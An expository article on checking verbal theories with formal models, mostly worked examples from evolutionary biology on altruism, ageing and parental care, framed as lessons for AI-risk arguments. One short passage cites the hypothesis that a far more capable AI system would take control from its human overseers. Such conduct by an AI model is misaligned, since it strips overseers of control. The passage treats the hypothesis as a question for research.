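# Formalizing verbal theories in psychology and evolutionary biology, and what it teaches about arguments on AI risk

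## What it means to check a verbal argument with a formal model

Scientists often start with a verbal theory, an explanation in ordinary language whose assumptions and inferences nobody has written as equations, code or logic. Formalizing the theory means restating its assumptions as a formal model, in mathematics, logic or a computer program, and then deriving or computing what follows from them. In evolutionary biology, R. A. Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane used mathematics in the 1930s and 1940s to reconcile Mendel's genetics with Darwin's natural selection. Since about 2019, many psychologists have urged their own field to formalize its theories, though some colleagues doubt that equations will fix weak ones. Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also tried to formalize arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous.

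Guest and Martin (2021) give a small example in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*. A customer can have two 12-inch pizzas or one 18-inch pizza. The single pizza is the bigger meal, although the pair looks bigger because the two diameters add up to 24 inches. The area of a circle is π times the square of its radius, so the single pizza has an area of π × 9², about 254 square inches, and the pair has a total area of 2 × π × 6², about 226.

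The customer who chose the pair was also calculating, probably by adding diameters, but had never said so and could not check it. To write the formula down, the customer has to name the quantity of interest. The formula also covers other cases, such as the diameter at which a single pizza matches two 12-inch ones, which is 12 × √2, or just under 17 inches. It also makes clear that the comparison ignores thickness. If the small pizzas are more than an eighth thicker than the large one, the pair is more food after all. Guest and Martin claim more generally that modelling forces researchers to specify intuitions that would otherwise go unexamined. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, had argued much the same about social science. He wrote that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but one with hidden assumptions and untested consistency, so the choice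 is whether to make it explicit.

### Valid inference and true premises

A formal model can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows, and sound if it is valid and has true premises. "All fish can fly, trout are fish, so trout can fly" is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false.

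Gunawardena (2014), in *Models in biology*, describes every mathematical model, however elaborate, as a set of assumptions and the conclusions deduced from them. Anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusions, unless the modeller made a mistake, so Gunawardena advises readers to ask whether they believe the assumptions. The best way to check for mistakes is to redo the calculation by a different method.

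False premises can be hard to spot in a formal model because notation makes them look official. Biologists who want the speed of a reaction in which A and B combine into C routinely write it as k[A][B], a constant times the two concentrations. Gunawardena points out that this "law of mass action" is no law of chemistry. When hydrogen and bromine gas form hydrogen bromide, the rate is

k₁[H₂][Br₂]^(3/2) / ([Br₂] + k₂[HBr]),

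which is nothing like a simple product. A derivation that started from the product could be flawless at every step and still be wrong about this reaction. Gunawardena does not want biologists to give up mass action, which has served well for enzymes. He wants them to recognize that a model built on approximation and guesswork is a test of its own assumptions, or, in a phrase he takes from the pharmacologist James Black, one of the "accurate descriptions of our pathetic thinking about nature".

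### Proof-of-concept models

Evolutionary biologists use simple formal models called proof-of-concept models to test whether a verbal argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions, not to predict data. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) places these models at one end of a continuum. At the other end are models that researchers fit directly to data, such as models of how DNA sequences change, which are used to reconstruct the family trees of species.

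Servedio and colleagues compare modelling with experiment. An experimenter starts from a hypothesis, works out what it predicts, gathers data and compares the two. A modeller starts from the same hypothesis and verbal prediction, writes the assumptions as mathematics, analyses them and compares the result with the prediction. If they disagree, that form of the hypothesis is disproved. Theorists are often asked how they will test such a model. Servedio and colleagues answer that the model is itself the test of whether the verbal account is "sound" (logicians would say "valid"). Data are used to test whether the theory applies to a particular organism. For example, biologists bred spider mites over many generations to find out whether a theory about how many sons and daughters a mother should produce applied to mites, not to check the theory's algebra.

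The parallel is weak where the verbal argument has to be translated into a model. If the model doesn't match the verbal prediction, the argument may be bad, or the modeller may have left out something the argument's author meant. Partly for this reason, Servedio and colleagues sort a model's assumptions into three classes, which they illustrate with a model William Rice published in 1984. Rice examined the verbal claim that selection acting in opposite directions on males and females can maintain sexual dimorphism, a lasting difference between the sexes. His model follows a single gene with two versions, or alleles.

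- Critical assumptions belong to the hypothesis itself. In Rice's model, one allele gives higher fitness in males and the other in females, and the sexes differ because the population keeps both. A model that gets these wrong is not a test of the verbal claim, and if nature does not meet them the exercise has no biological meaning.
- Exploratory assumptions are those that the modeller varies to see how far the hypothesis reaches. Rice varied dominance, which is how strongly an allele shows when an individual has only one copy of it, and the gene's location, on the X chromosome or on an ordinary chromosome (an autosome).
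- Logistical assumptions are there only to keep the model solvable. Rice's were random mating, an infinitely large population and generations that do not overlap. Theorists know from long use what these do to a model. Where they do not know, they have to check robustness: whether the result survives when such assumptions change.

Servedio and colleagues suspect that much of the distrust of models is distrust of their logistical assumptions, and they hold theorists responsible for telling readers what kind each assumption is.

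Later work on the same problem shows that sorting assumptions is harder than the list suggests. Rice found that dominance makes no difference on an autosome but does on the X chromosome. Hitchcock and Gardner (2020) restate his conditions in *A gene's-eye view of sexual antagonism*. At full strength, a rare new allele raises the fitness of one sex by S and lowers that of the other by T, and a single copy has a fraction h of the full effect. On an autosome, carriers of both sexes have one copy, so the gain is hS and the loss is hT. The h cancels, and the allele spreads if S > T. On the X chromosome, the allele acts at full strength in males because they have only one X, but X chromosomes spend twice as much time in females as in males. The allele therefore spreads if S > 2hT when it helps males, and if S > T/(2h) when it helps females. If h is one fifth, the gain must be more than 0.4 times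 the loss for an allele that helps males, and more than 2.5 times the loss for one that helps females.

The cancellation on autosomes depends on h being the same in both sexes. Researchers have since argued that an allele will often be partly dominant in the sex it helps and partly recessive in the sex it harms, which is called dominance reversal. The autosomal condition then becomes (1 − h)S > hT, so when h is one fifth, an allele can spread even if the harm is almost four times the benefit.

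This bears directly on the verbal claim, which was that opposed selection *maintains* a difference. For both alleles to persist, each must be able to spread when it is the rare one. Connallon and Chenoweth (2019), in *Dominance reversals and the maintenance of genetic variation for fitness*, give the condition for an autosomal gene:

s_m h_m / (1 − h_f + s_m h_m) < s_f < s_m (1 − h_m) / (h_f (1 − s_m))

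Here s_m and s_f are the fractions of fitness that a male or a female loses by having two copies of the wrong allele, and h_m and h_f are the shares of that loss that one copy causes. If the loss to males is 10 per cent and both h values are one half, the two alleles persist only when the loss to females is between about 9.1 and 11.1 per cent. If both h values are one quarter, a partial reversal of dominance, the range is about 3.2 to 33 per cent. If the loss to males is only 1 per cent and both h values are one half, the loss to females must be between 0.99 and 1.01 per cent. So the claim that opposed selection *can* maintain a difference still holds, but whether it often does so depends on dominance, which Rice treated as exploratory in his model. The theory gave biologists a reason to look for dominance reversal, and Connallon and Chenoweth report that a study of seed beetles found signs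 of it across the genome.

### Fitness, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Several well-known formalizations in biology concern altruism. An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines an organism's behavior as altruistic when it raises the fitness of others and lowers its own. This definition doesn't involve motives, so an insect can be an altruist. Altruism is puzzling because altruists leave fewer offspring than they otherwise would, so natural selection ought to remove the trait.

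The usual solution depends on relatedness. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, measured it as the proportion of an individual's genes that a relative carries as replicas, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Later theorists often measure it against the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022) gives the formula R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the probability that the actor and the recipient carry identical copies of the allele and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. If Q is 0.5 and Q̄ is 0, relatedness is 0.5. If Q̄ is also 0.5, relatedness is zero, however many genes the two share, because helping the recipient favours the allele no more than helping a random member of the population. Relatedness is negative if the recipient is less similar to the actor than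 average.

According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a trait if and only if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the actor. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hamilton also defined inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own reproductive success, minus the part due to its neighbours' behaviour, plus its effects on their reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Biologists have estimated these quantities in the wild. In long-tailed tits, small birds that sometimes help at a relative's nest, *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (2014) put the cost of the helper's lower survival at 0.0287 "genetic equivalents". Multiplying out the study's figures gives a benefit, weighted by relatedness, of about 0.048, which exceeds the cost and so satisfies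 the rule. Nearly all of this benefit comes from extra surviving young in the brood.

### What a formalization can turn up

Sometimes a formal model confirms that the conclusion of a verbal argument follows from its premises. The compartments inside a cell constantly exchange material in small packets, yet stay different from one another. The cell biologist Tom Rapoport suspected that there was a simple reason, and he and the physicist Reinhart Heinrich built a model with two compartments, two kinds of coat protein that form the packets, and two sets of proteins that let packets fuse with a compartment. If each set binds better to a different coat, and this preference exceeds a threshold, compartments that start out identical become different and stay different. The premises are still untested, because the model uses no data and, according to Gunawardena, nobody seems to have run the obvious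 experiment.

In other cases, as with the pizzas, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The argument then fails, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

A third result, probably the most instructive, is that the conclusion holds only under a hidden assumption, a premise that the verbal argument needs but does not state. For example, the verbal claim that selection favouring different alleles in the two sexes will preserve both leaves out a condition. In the algebra, both alleles are preserved only if selection is very strong, the losses in the two sexes are nearly equal, or there is dominance reversal.

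Formalizing a sentence can also reveal that it makes several claims. Hamilton's rule is an example, although it was mathematical from the start. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, shows that r, b and c mean different things in different versions of the rule. In the most general version, all three are statistical associations, computed from complete information about who reproduced and who interacted with whom. That version holds for every case of natural selection because it describes one total in two ways, just as winning a US presidential election and winning more than 269 electoral votes are the same result. It therefore cannot predict anything. Another version, with stronger assumptions, can predict which behaviours will be stable. Biologists who call the rule universal and biologists who call it a useful predictor may both be right, because they may mean different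 versions. In the continuing debate, van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a nested family of rules for the different ways in which fitness can depend on social behaviour. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his paper, supports this approach because real cooperation does not fit the simple addition of effects that Hamilton's rule assumes.

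It is easy to conclude too much from even a clean result. Servedio and colleagues note that a model can show the range of conditions under which something evolves without making clear whether that range is "big" or "little". They consider overgeneralization from models, by authors and by those who cite them, the greatest source of error in what biologists conclude from theory.

### Why researchers on AI risk care

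Servedio and colleagues also argue that where experiment is out of reach, it is far better to model how things might have gone than to accept ignorance. They are mostly thinking of processes too slow to watch, such as the formation of most species, whereas with AI the obstacle is often danger. For example, some hypothesize that an AI system far more capable than its human overseers would take control from them. Researchers can study parts of this hypothesis on existing systems, under containment, but the decisive experiment would be to build such a system and see what it did. If the hypothesis were true, there might be no way to undo the result. Much of the case for or against it therefore rests on argument, and researchers can check whether an argument is valid without endangering anyone. This check doesn't resolve disputes about the premises, and some authors suspect that the risk of human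 extinction from AI may be impossible to study formally.

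## Two evolutionary arguments undone by effects that cancel

A person who reasons in words may follow one effect of a cause and overlook another that works against it. Evolutionary biologists did this when they argued that species whose members stay near their birthplace should evolve altruism, and that species in dangerous surroundings should evolve to age faster. In the simplest models of both arguments, the effect they overlooked exactly cancels the one they considered. Both conclusions can still be true, but only under conditions that the verbal arguments left out.

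### Why living near kin does not by itself favour altruism

Hamilton called populations "viscous" if their members move little from their birthplace. In 1964 he proposed that viscosity could favour altruism even if altruists help whoever is nearby, because their neighbours will tend to be relatives. According to Servedio and colleagues, biologists long assumed, often without giving a reason, that limited dispersal was enough on its own to favour altruism.

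But neighbouring kin also compete with each other. If an altruist helps a related neighbour to raise more young, those young may take places to live from the young of other relatives. In *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* (1992), Taylor pointed out that Hamilton's 1964 paper had already mentioned that an altruistic gene would progress more slowly in a population divided into groups with fixed resources. Hamilton credited the observation to a 1924 paper by Haldane, and by 1971 he was calling such populations "rather hostile to altruism". The gene would still spread if competition only slowed it, so biologists needed to know how large the effect was.

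D. S. Wilson and colleagues simulated breeding females on a grid and found that selection on an altruistic gene was the same at every rate of dispersal. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, then derived the same result algebraically for a population divided into many patches. In the asexual version of his model, each patch has N breeding females, and every generation goes through four steps:

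1. A female who behaves altruistically loses c offspring. The N females on her patch, including her, gain b offspring between them, or b/N each.
2. All the females produce many young and die.
3. Each of the young moves to a distant patch with probability d, or stays with probability k = 1 − d.
4. The young on each patch, both natives and immigrants, compete for its N breeding places.

The next quantity to find is R, the average relatedness between a female and the young born on her patch, including her own. It equals the relatedness between two young picked at random from the patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother and are genetically identical. Otherwise they have different mothers, who can be related only if both stayed where they were born. This has probability k², and the relatedness is then R again. So

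R = 1/N + k²R(N − 1)/N, which gives R = (1/N) / (1 − k²(N − 1)/N).

With ten females per patch and one young in ten dispersing, R is 0.1/0.271, or about 0.37. Anyone who ignores competition will apply Hamilton's rule as bR > c and conclude that altruism spreads if b/c is above 2.7.

To include competition, count the young that lose their places. The altruistic act adds b − c young to the patch. A fraction k of these stay and displace others, and a fraction k of those displaced are natives, whose average relatedness to the altruist is R. The altruist's inclusive fitness therefore changes by

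W = bR − c − k²R(b − c).

The formula for R implies that R(1 − k²) = (1 − k²R)/N. Substituting this into W gives

W = (1 − k²R)(b/N − c).

The first factor is always positive, so the trait spreads only if b/N > c, whatever the rate of dispersal. Because b/N is the altruist's own share of the benefit, selection favours helping only when the helper herself gains more than she loses, in which case helping isn't altruism. For example, suppose c = 1 and b = 5. If we ignore competition, the altruist's inclusive fitness rises by 0.85. Competition reduces it by 1.20, for a net loss of 0.35.

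The table gives the thresholds for patches of ten.

| Share of young that disperse (d) | Relatedness (R) | b/c needed, ignoring competition | b/c needed in Taylor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 10 |

The two thresholds are equal at full dispersal, when a female's only relatives among the young on her patch are her own offspring. As dispersal falls, relatedness rises, and competition between relatives rises to match it.

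Hamilton's rule still gives the correct condition if biologists measure relatedness against local competitors, as *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) explains. Taylor's formulas show how. In the formula for relatedness from the previous section, (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), Q is R, about 0.37, and Q̄ is the altruist's average relatedness to the young that the extra offspring displace. That average is k²R, or about 0.30. Relatedness is then exactly 0.1, so the rule requires b/c to be above 10, as in the model.

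Taylor got the same threshold for sexual species, including those like ants and bees in which males have only one set of chromosomes. His more general model placed one breeder at each point of a grid and allowed any pattern of dispersal, as long as all sites were alike and the environment had no room for extra individuals. In this model, plants that drop their seeds close by evolve to compete with their neighbours for resources as hard as they would with strangers, even though the neighbours are relatives. Grafen and Archetti (2008) developed the theory further for populations of fixed total size in which all individuals are equivalent.

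### Conditions that restore the effect

Taylor himself described one way to avoid this cancellation, which is to change when the help takes place. Suppose that each of the ten females has five young, and that the young help one another just before they disperse. b must still be more than ten times c, but fifty individuals now share the benefit. A helper that gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide a benefit of 11 gets back only 0.22, so the act is altruistic by any definition, and selection still favours it. It can evolve because the young live among close kin when they help, then scatter before they compete.

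Overlapping generations also restore the effect. Suppose that each breeder in Taylor's model has an even chance of surviving to breed again, and that the young compete only for the places of those that die. Surviving adults stay where they are, which raises relatedness on the patch to about 0.46 when N is 10 and d is 0.1. Competition does not rise as much, and the threshold for b/c falls from 10 to about 7.2. Relatedness alone would give a threshold of 2.2, so competition still cancels most of the advantage.

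Another possibility is what Hamilton called elastic expansion, in which a patch has room for the extra young. Taylor noted that this cannot go on indefinitely in one place, so an altruistic gene would have to keep reaching new patches with room. Differences in dispersal between the sexes also matter, but they don't always favour altruism. In one of Taylor's examples, plants grow in a line, their ovules stay put and their pollen travels to adjacent sites. A plant that helped neighbours two or more sites away would reduce its inclusive fitness, even if helping did not directly reduce its own survival or reproduction.

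Theorists have since added many variations. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists models in which limited dispersal does favour altruism, for example because relatives disperse together, because colonists find empty sites, or because altruists disperse less than cheats. In other variations, the effects still cancel. *Kin selection of time travel* examines dormancy, which spreads offspring over time much as dispersal spreads them over space, and reports that altruism does not depend on the rate of dormancy either, provided the rate is the same at all densities.

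Whitlock (2011) argues that competition exactly cancels the benefits of cooperation only under restrictive conditions. Those conditions fail when a population's effective size, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random genetic change, is smaller than its actual number of breeders. This is common in nature. Altruism can then evolve, and does so more easily when individuals disperse less. If Whitlock is right, Hamilton's conclusion may often be true. But limited dispersal alone is still not a sufficient explanation, because a biologist also has to say what keeps competition from canceling the benefit.

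### Extra mortality and the pace of ageing

Senescence is the decline in survival and fertility with age. George Williams argued in 1957 that faster senescence should evolve where more adults die. Few individuals in a dangerous place reach old age, so building a body that lasts seems pointless. Williams also argued that some genes benefit the young and harm the old, and that such genes should spread more easily when there are few old individuals to harm. He made his case in words, without a mathematical model. Later authors usually stated his claim in terms of extrinsic mortality, or death from outside causes such as predators and bad weather, and assumed that these causes kill equally at all ages.

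In 1966 Hamilton, who also worked on ageing, supplied mathematics for calculating how strongly selection acts at each age. Let l(x) be the probability of surviving to age x, f(x) the number of offspring at that age, and r the population's growth rate. The weight of reproduction at age x is then

l(x) f(x) e^(−rx).

The last factor discounts late offspring because, in a growing population, an offspring born later makes up a smaller share of the total. The growth rate is the value of r for which the weights for all ages add up to 1.

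If mortality rises by m at every age, survival to age x falls to l(x)e^(−mx), which is the effect Williams had in mind. But the population also grows more slowly. If its growth rate is r − m, the discount becomes e^(−rx)e^(mx), and the e^(mx) cancels the e^(−mx) exactly. The weights therefore still add up to 1, which confirms that r − m is the new growth rate. No weight has changed, so selection on ageing hasn't changed either. In 2019, Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown's *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis* extended this proof to selection on any trait that the extra deaths do not themselves alter.

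Suppose that all deaths have outside causes, at a rate of 0.1 a year, and that the population is growing at the same rate. The probability of reaching age 10 is 0.37 and the growth discount is also 0.37, so their product is about 0.14. If mortality doubles to 0.2, the probability of reaching age 10 falls to 0.14, but the population stops growing, so the discount becomes 1 and the product is still about 0.14.

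de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, give an example without exponentials. They imagine bats and mice that differ only in survival, which is 60 per cent from one breeding season to the next for bats and 20 per cent for mice. Each species has five young at a time. One type breeds once and dies, while another can live to breed twice. A second breeding season raises a bat's expected lifetime number of offspring from 3 to 4.8, an increase of 60 per cent, but a mouse's only from 1 to 1.2. It therefore looks as if selection for a longer-lasting body should be much stronger in bats. But the bat population also grows three times as fast, so a bat's late young lose three times as much value relative to its early young. In both species, the type that can breed twice multiplies 17 per cent faster than the type that breeds once.

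### How crowding changes the result

Crowding eventually reduces births or survival enough to stop any population from growing. Then r is zero, and late offspring no longer lose value. Whether Williams's prediction holds depends on which individuals the crowding harms.

Suppose that crowding kills only newborns. If outside mortality rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the population thins out and more newborns survive, until births balance deaths again. Their better survival multiplies the weights of all ages by the same amount, so it does not favour any age over another. Survival to age 10 still falls from 0.37 to 0.14, and now no change in the growth discount offsets the fall. Late life therefore counts for less, and selection favours faster ageing, as Williams predicted. The result is the same if crowding reduces fertility equally at all ages, because a newborn that dies at once has the same effect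 on the population as one that was never born.

If crowding instead reduces survival equally at all ages, the prediction fails again. An extra 0.1 of outside mortality thins the population until mortality from crowding has fallen by 0.1, so total mortality, and therefore selection, returns to its original level.

Peter Abrams published these results in 1993. In 2020, *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*, by Day and Abrams, illustrated them with a species that lives for at most two years. A newborn survives to age one with probability px, and a one-year-old survives to age two with probability p(1 − x). Here p is the chance of escaping outside causes of death, and a higher x means better early survival, worse late survival and so faster ageing. The species has one offspring at age one and nine at age two. If the population grows without limit, the best value of x is 0.6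 for any p. If crowding reduces fertility, the best value is 1/2 + 1/(18p), which rises as p falls, as Williams predicted. But the effect is tiny in this example. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the best x rises only from 0.562 to 0.569.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated competition between a type that ages and a type that does not age but has fewer young, under ten different forms of crowding. For each level of outside mortality, they found the lowest fertility at which the non-ageing type could win. If that threshold rises with mortality, danger favours ageing. It made little difference whether crowding acted continuously or in occasional crashes. What mattered was which individuals it harmed:

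| What crowding reduces | What more outside mortality favours |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the population grows without limit) | No change in ageing |
| Survival, equally at all ages | No change in ageing |
| Births, newborn survival or the chance of finding a territory | Faster ageing |
| Survival of adults only | Slower ageing |

The last row shows the opposite of what Williams predicted. When crowding kills mainly older individuals, a rise in outside mortality means that a larger share of all deaths comes from causes that affect young and old alike. The old are then at less of a disadvantage, so selection favors a durable body more strongly.

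Here the form of crowding determines whether the effect of danger on ageing is positive, negative or zero. A modeller might easily choose it for convenience, since the verbal hypothesis does not mention crowding and something has to stop the population from growing. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* argues that this dependence on crowding is why the role of outside mortality has been so controversial, and that simple predictions in one direction will often fail.

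### How the verbal version outlived its refutation

De Vries and colleagues trace the mathematical objections to Williams's claim back to 1970, but many biologists continued to present it as what theory predicts. In 2007, *Predation by Bears Drives Senescence in Natural Populations of Salmon* described faster ageing under higher outside mortality as part of the classic theory and said that it had broad support, though it also noted opposing results. *Parallel evolution of senescence in annual fishes in response to extrinsic mortality* presented the same prediction in 2013, twenty years after Abrams's paper. In 2014, *Interaction Mortality* noted that the idea had survived even though modelling had refuted it.

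The prediction also spread to the study of human behaviour. Nettle (2022), in *Live fast and die young (maybe)*, recalls that behavioural scientists liked to link the pattern of living fast and dying young to evolutionary theory. He thinks the pattern is real and fairly general, but the claim that theory predicts it is a problem because evolutionary biologists had never agreed that Williams's argument was correct. Nettle calls this lack of agreement "a well-kept secret". The 2024 review *The evolution of ageing* still describes the prediction as a central tenet of the classic theories, under a heading that calls the matter an ongoing debate.

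Moorad and colleagues think the idea has lasted because it gives an intuitive explanation for patterns biologists see in nature. In 2019 they tried to persuade biologists to abandon it. They agreed with Williams that extra deaths leave fewer individuals exposed to selection at late ages, but wrote that he failed to account for how those deaths also slow population growth. They concluded that outside mortality can affect the evolution of ageing only if it acts differently at different ages.

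Day and Abrams replied that this was wrong too. In their two-year species, the extra deaths and the effects of crowding are both the same at all ages, yet selection on ageing still changes. They also explained how other theorists had reached conflicting conclusions. Hal Caswell, who co-wrote *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* (2016), considered in other work only forms of crowding equivalent to a uniform reduction in survival, and found that Williams's prediction never holds. Jack da Silva claimed in 2018 that it always holds under crowding. According to Day and Abrams, da Silva set growth to zero without including whatever had stopped it, and so followed only the effect that Williams had followed. Writing their arguments as equations did not keep these theorists from leaving something out, but it let others find the omissions.

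Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow (2020) replied in *George C. Williams' problematic model of selection and senescence* that much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "extrinsic mortality". Day and Abrams meant the direct effect of, say, a new predator, before the population responds, while Silvertown and colleagues meant the total effect, after crowding has eased and births and deaths have adjusted. If, after these adjustments, mortality has risen equally at all ages and nothing else has changed, selection stays the same. If fertility has risen as well, selection changes, but in their view this is not a change in extrinsic mortality alone. They accepted that each side was right under its own definition.

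They still wanted biologists to stop using Williams's model. Hamilton's equations cover every case, and they contradict Williams's claim that juvenile deaths have no influence on ageing. Day and Abrams, by contrast, thought Williams had reasoned correctly about survival and had implicitly assumed that crowding affects all ages alike, which makes his conclusion right when crowding reduces fertility. Their definition seems more useful for prediction, because a biologist who hears that a predator has reached an island knows the direct effect, at least roughly, but will learn the total effect only after the population has adjusted. But the biologist still cannot predict how ageing will evolve without knowing how crowding affects the population there.

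### What studies of animals have found

Comparisons between species often fit Williams's prediction. Vertebrates that fly, live in trees or burrow tend to live longer than others of the same size, and poisonous amphibians live longer than harmless ones. In one analysis of land vertebrates, mortality among young adults, used as a measure of outside mortality, accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in ageing.

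Moorad and colleagues do not accept these comparisons as support. Flight or poison may protect adults more than juveniles, in which case the danger isn't equal at all ages and Hamilton's equations already predict slower ageing. Their example is the ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 500 years. Its hard shell and burrowing suggest few outside dangers, and as few as 2 per cent of adults die each year. But in many years hardly any young clams establish themselves, and heavy losses among the young combined with safety for adults should favour slow ageing. Many studies also measure lifespan and treat it as ageing. Animals that never aged would still live shorter lives in more dangerous places, so a link between danger and short lifespan could appear without any ageing.

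Experiments allow more control over the cause of death. Stephen Stearns and colleagues kept fruit flies at constant density and killed more adults in some populations than in others. After 50 generations, lifespans differed by 7 per cent, in the direction Williams predicted. Moorad and colleagues consider this a modest result and point out that the treatment killed adults but spared larvae, so it did not test the effect of mortality that is equal at all ages. De Vries and colleagues suggest that in a similar experiment without constant density, the remaining flies might survive better because they have more room, until total mortality is the same as before. If ageing then did not change, some biologists would take this as evidence against Williams, while others would say that the treatment had failed. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both views.

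Results from wild populations are mixed. Opossums on an island with fewer predators age more slowly than those on the mainland, as Williams predicted. Guppies from streams with more predators age more slowly than guppies from safer streams, contrary to his prediction. Salmon also age more slowly where bears kill many of them, but those bears mainly take fish that are already deteriorating. When predators pick out the frail, selection favours bodies that stay in good condition, regardless of the effect of crowding.

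De Vries and colleagues suggest that the many comparisons that fit Williams's prediction may be indirect evidence that crowding usually harms the young. This is plausible, but the same comparisons would also fit if flight, poison and shells protect adults more than juveniles, as Moorad and colleagues propose. To tell these explanations apart, biologists would need to measure how a danger affects each age, whether it is worse for individuals that are already ageing, and how births and deaths respond when population density falls. Day and Abrams ask for all three measurements, but De Vries and colleagues report that studies of outside mortality usually lack the last one.

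## Parental care, sexual reproduction and mate choice: errors that simple models exposed

Biologists needed some algebra to find the gaps in the arguments about altruism and ageing. Much simpler mathematics shows that other verbal arguments fail, including three about why mothers usually care for their young more than fathers do, why so many species reproduce sexually, and why female stalk-eyed flies prefer males with long eyestalks.

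### Trivers's argument about parental care

The female raises the young alone in about 90 per cent of mammal species, and the male does so in none. In most birds, both parents care for the young. Among fish, genera in which only males provide care outnumber those in which only females do by nine to one, but female care is more common across animals as a whole. Robert Trivers proposed an explanation in 1972. Eggs are much larger than sperm, so by fertilization a mother has invested more in each offspring than the father has. Trivers argued that she therefore has more to lose if the offspring dies for lack of care, and that selection will favour further investment by her more strongly than by him.

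Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle objected in 1976 that a parent cannot recover past investment, so selection should favour whatever produces the most offspring from now on. They called basing the decision on past investment the Concorde fallacy, after the airliner that Britain and France kept funding because they had already spent so much on it. In their example, a female can care for either her newborn brother or her own newborn child. She is equally related to both, so if her care would do each the same good, she should be indifferent, even though she has invested only in the child. Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, add that a parent's total investment in a brood can only grow, so if past investment decided the matter, no parent would ever abandon its young.

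Every offspring has one mother and one father, so males as a group have exactly as many offspring as females. R. A. Fisher used this constraint, now called the Fisher condition, to study sex ratios, and Queller later built a model on it in *Why do females care more than males?* (1997). The constraint counts against a defence of Trivers that avoids the fallacy by considering future reproduction. On that defence, a male would lose less than a female if a brood died, because males make sperm quickly and he could replace the brood sooner.

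In a population of 100 males and 100 females that produce 200 surviving offspring over their lifetimes, each sex averages two offspring per head. A male who never cared for his young and always found a willing mate could father, say, 20, but all the males could not do this, because they would have to father 2,000 offspring and the females produce only 200. A single male who deserts may father more than two, but only by fathering some that other males would otherwise have fathered. If every male deserts and 50 of the young die as a result, the average falls to 1.5 for both sexes. So males cannot on average gain more than females by deserting, and losing two offspring reduces the average father's lifetime reproduction by the same share as the average mother's.

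Another defence is that past investment matters because it changes the parent's present condition. Kokko and Jennions accept that it can, but doubt that this would make females care more. Producing eggs probably leaves a female in worse condition than her mate, so further care should harm her more than him. Biologists have used a similar argument to explain why males provide most of the care in many fish species.

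Trivers also argued from the male's side. Males compete for mates, and time spent on one female's young reduces a male's chances with others. Kokko and Jennions reply that this assumes the best response to stiff competition is to compete harder, when a male with young could instead stay and look after them. Biologists have used intense competition to explain why male white widow spiders put everything into mating with a single female, often losing the tips of their copulatory organs. Because competition has been used to explain both desertion and fidelity, the argument needs a further premise about what else a male could do.

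### The explanations that replaced it

In Queller's model, two differences between the sexes do favour care by females. One is uncertain paternity. If a female mates with several males and her partner has fathered only half of the brood, his care helps half as many of his own offspring as her care helps of hers.

The other is sexual selection, which makes some males much more successful at mating than others. Suppose that in the population above, 20 of the males father ten offspring each and the other 80 father none. The average is still two. But only males who have mated have any young to desert, and those males average ten. A father therefore has better prospects than the average male of mating with other females, and selection on how long fathers stay acts only on this successful group. Kokko and Jennions point out that this doesn't require a male to know how attractive he is.

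Kokko and Jennions predicted that, without such differences, the two sexes would evolve to care equally. In their model, if males desert early, more of them are looking for mates and each waits longer to find one, so a male gains more by staying longer with the young he already has. This prediction reached a well-known textbook, but Jennions later helped to overturn it. *Coevolution of parental investment and sexually selected traits drives sex-role divergence* (Fromhage and Jennions, 2016) showed that the earlier model had misapplied the Fisher condition.

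The condition equates the lifetime reproduction of males and females if equal numbers reach maturity, but not the prospects of those looking for mates at a given moment. The average male in the example has two offspring in his lifetime, even if he spends most of it waiting. The earlier model had also assumed that caring reduces a parent's future reproduction by delaying its return to the search for mates. But if the population is stable, a parent that resumes the search next month has the same prospects as one that resumes it today, provided it is still alive. Caring therefore reduces a parent's future reproduction only because the parent may die while doing it.

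In the corrected model, selection determines how much care a brood receives in total but not how the parents divide it. Their shares can drift, and if the sexes differ even slightly in what they lose or gain by caring, only one sex ends up providing care. Fromhage and Jennions then let mating traits, such as ornaments and weapons, evolve alongside care. The sex that cares less gains more from these traits, but they raise its risk of death, even while it is caring. Caring is then more dangerous for this sex, so it evolves to care even less. A small initial difference, such as the one between eggs and sperm, can therefore grow. Trivers and others had long claimed this without showing why selection would work that way.

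Kokko and Jennions had also predicted that males would care less for their offspring if competing for mates became more dangerous, because the surviving males would have more females to choose from. Fromhage and Jennions found that a male's greater risk of dying exactly cancels this advantage, much as effects cancel in Taylor's model of altruism.

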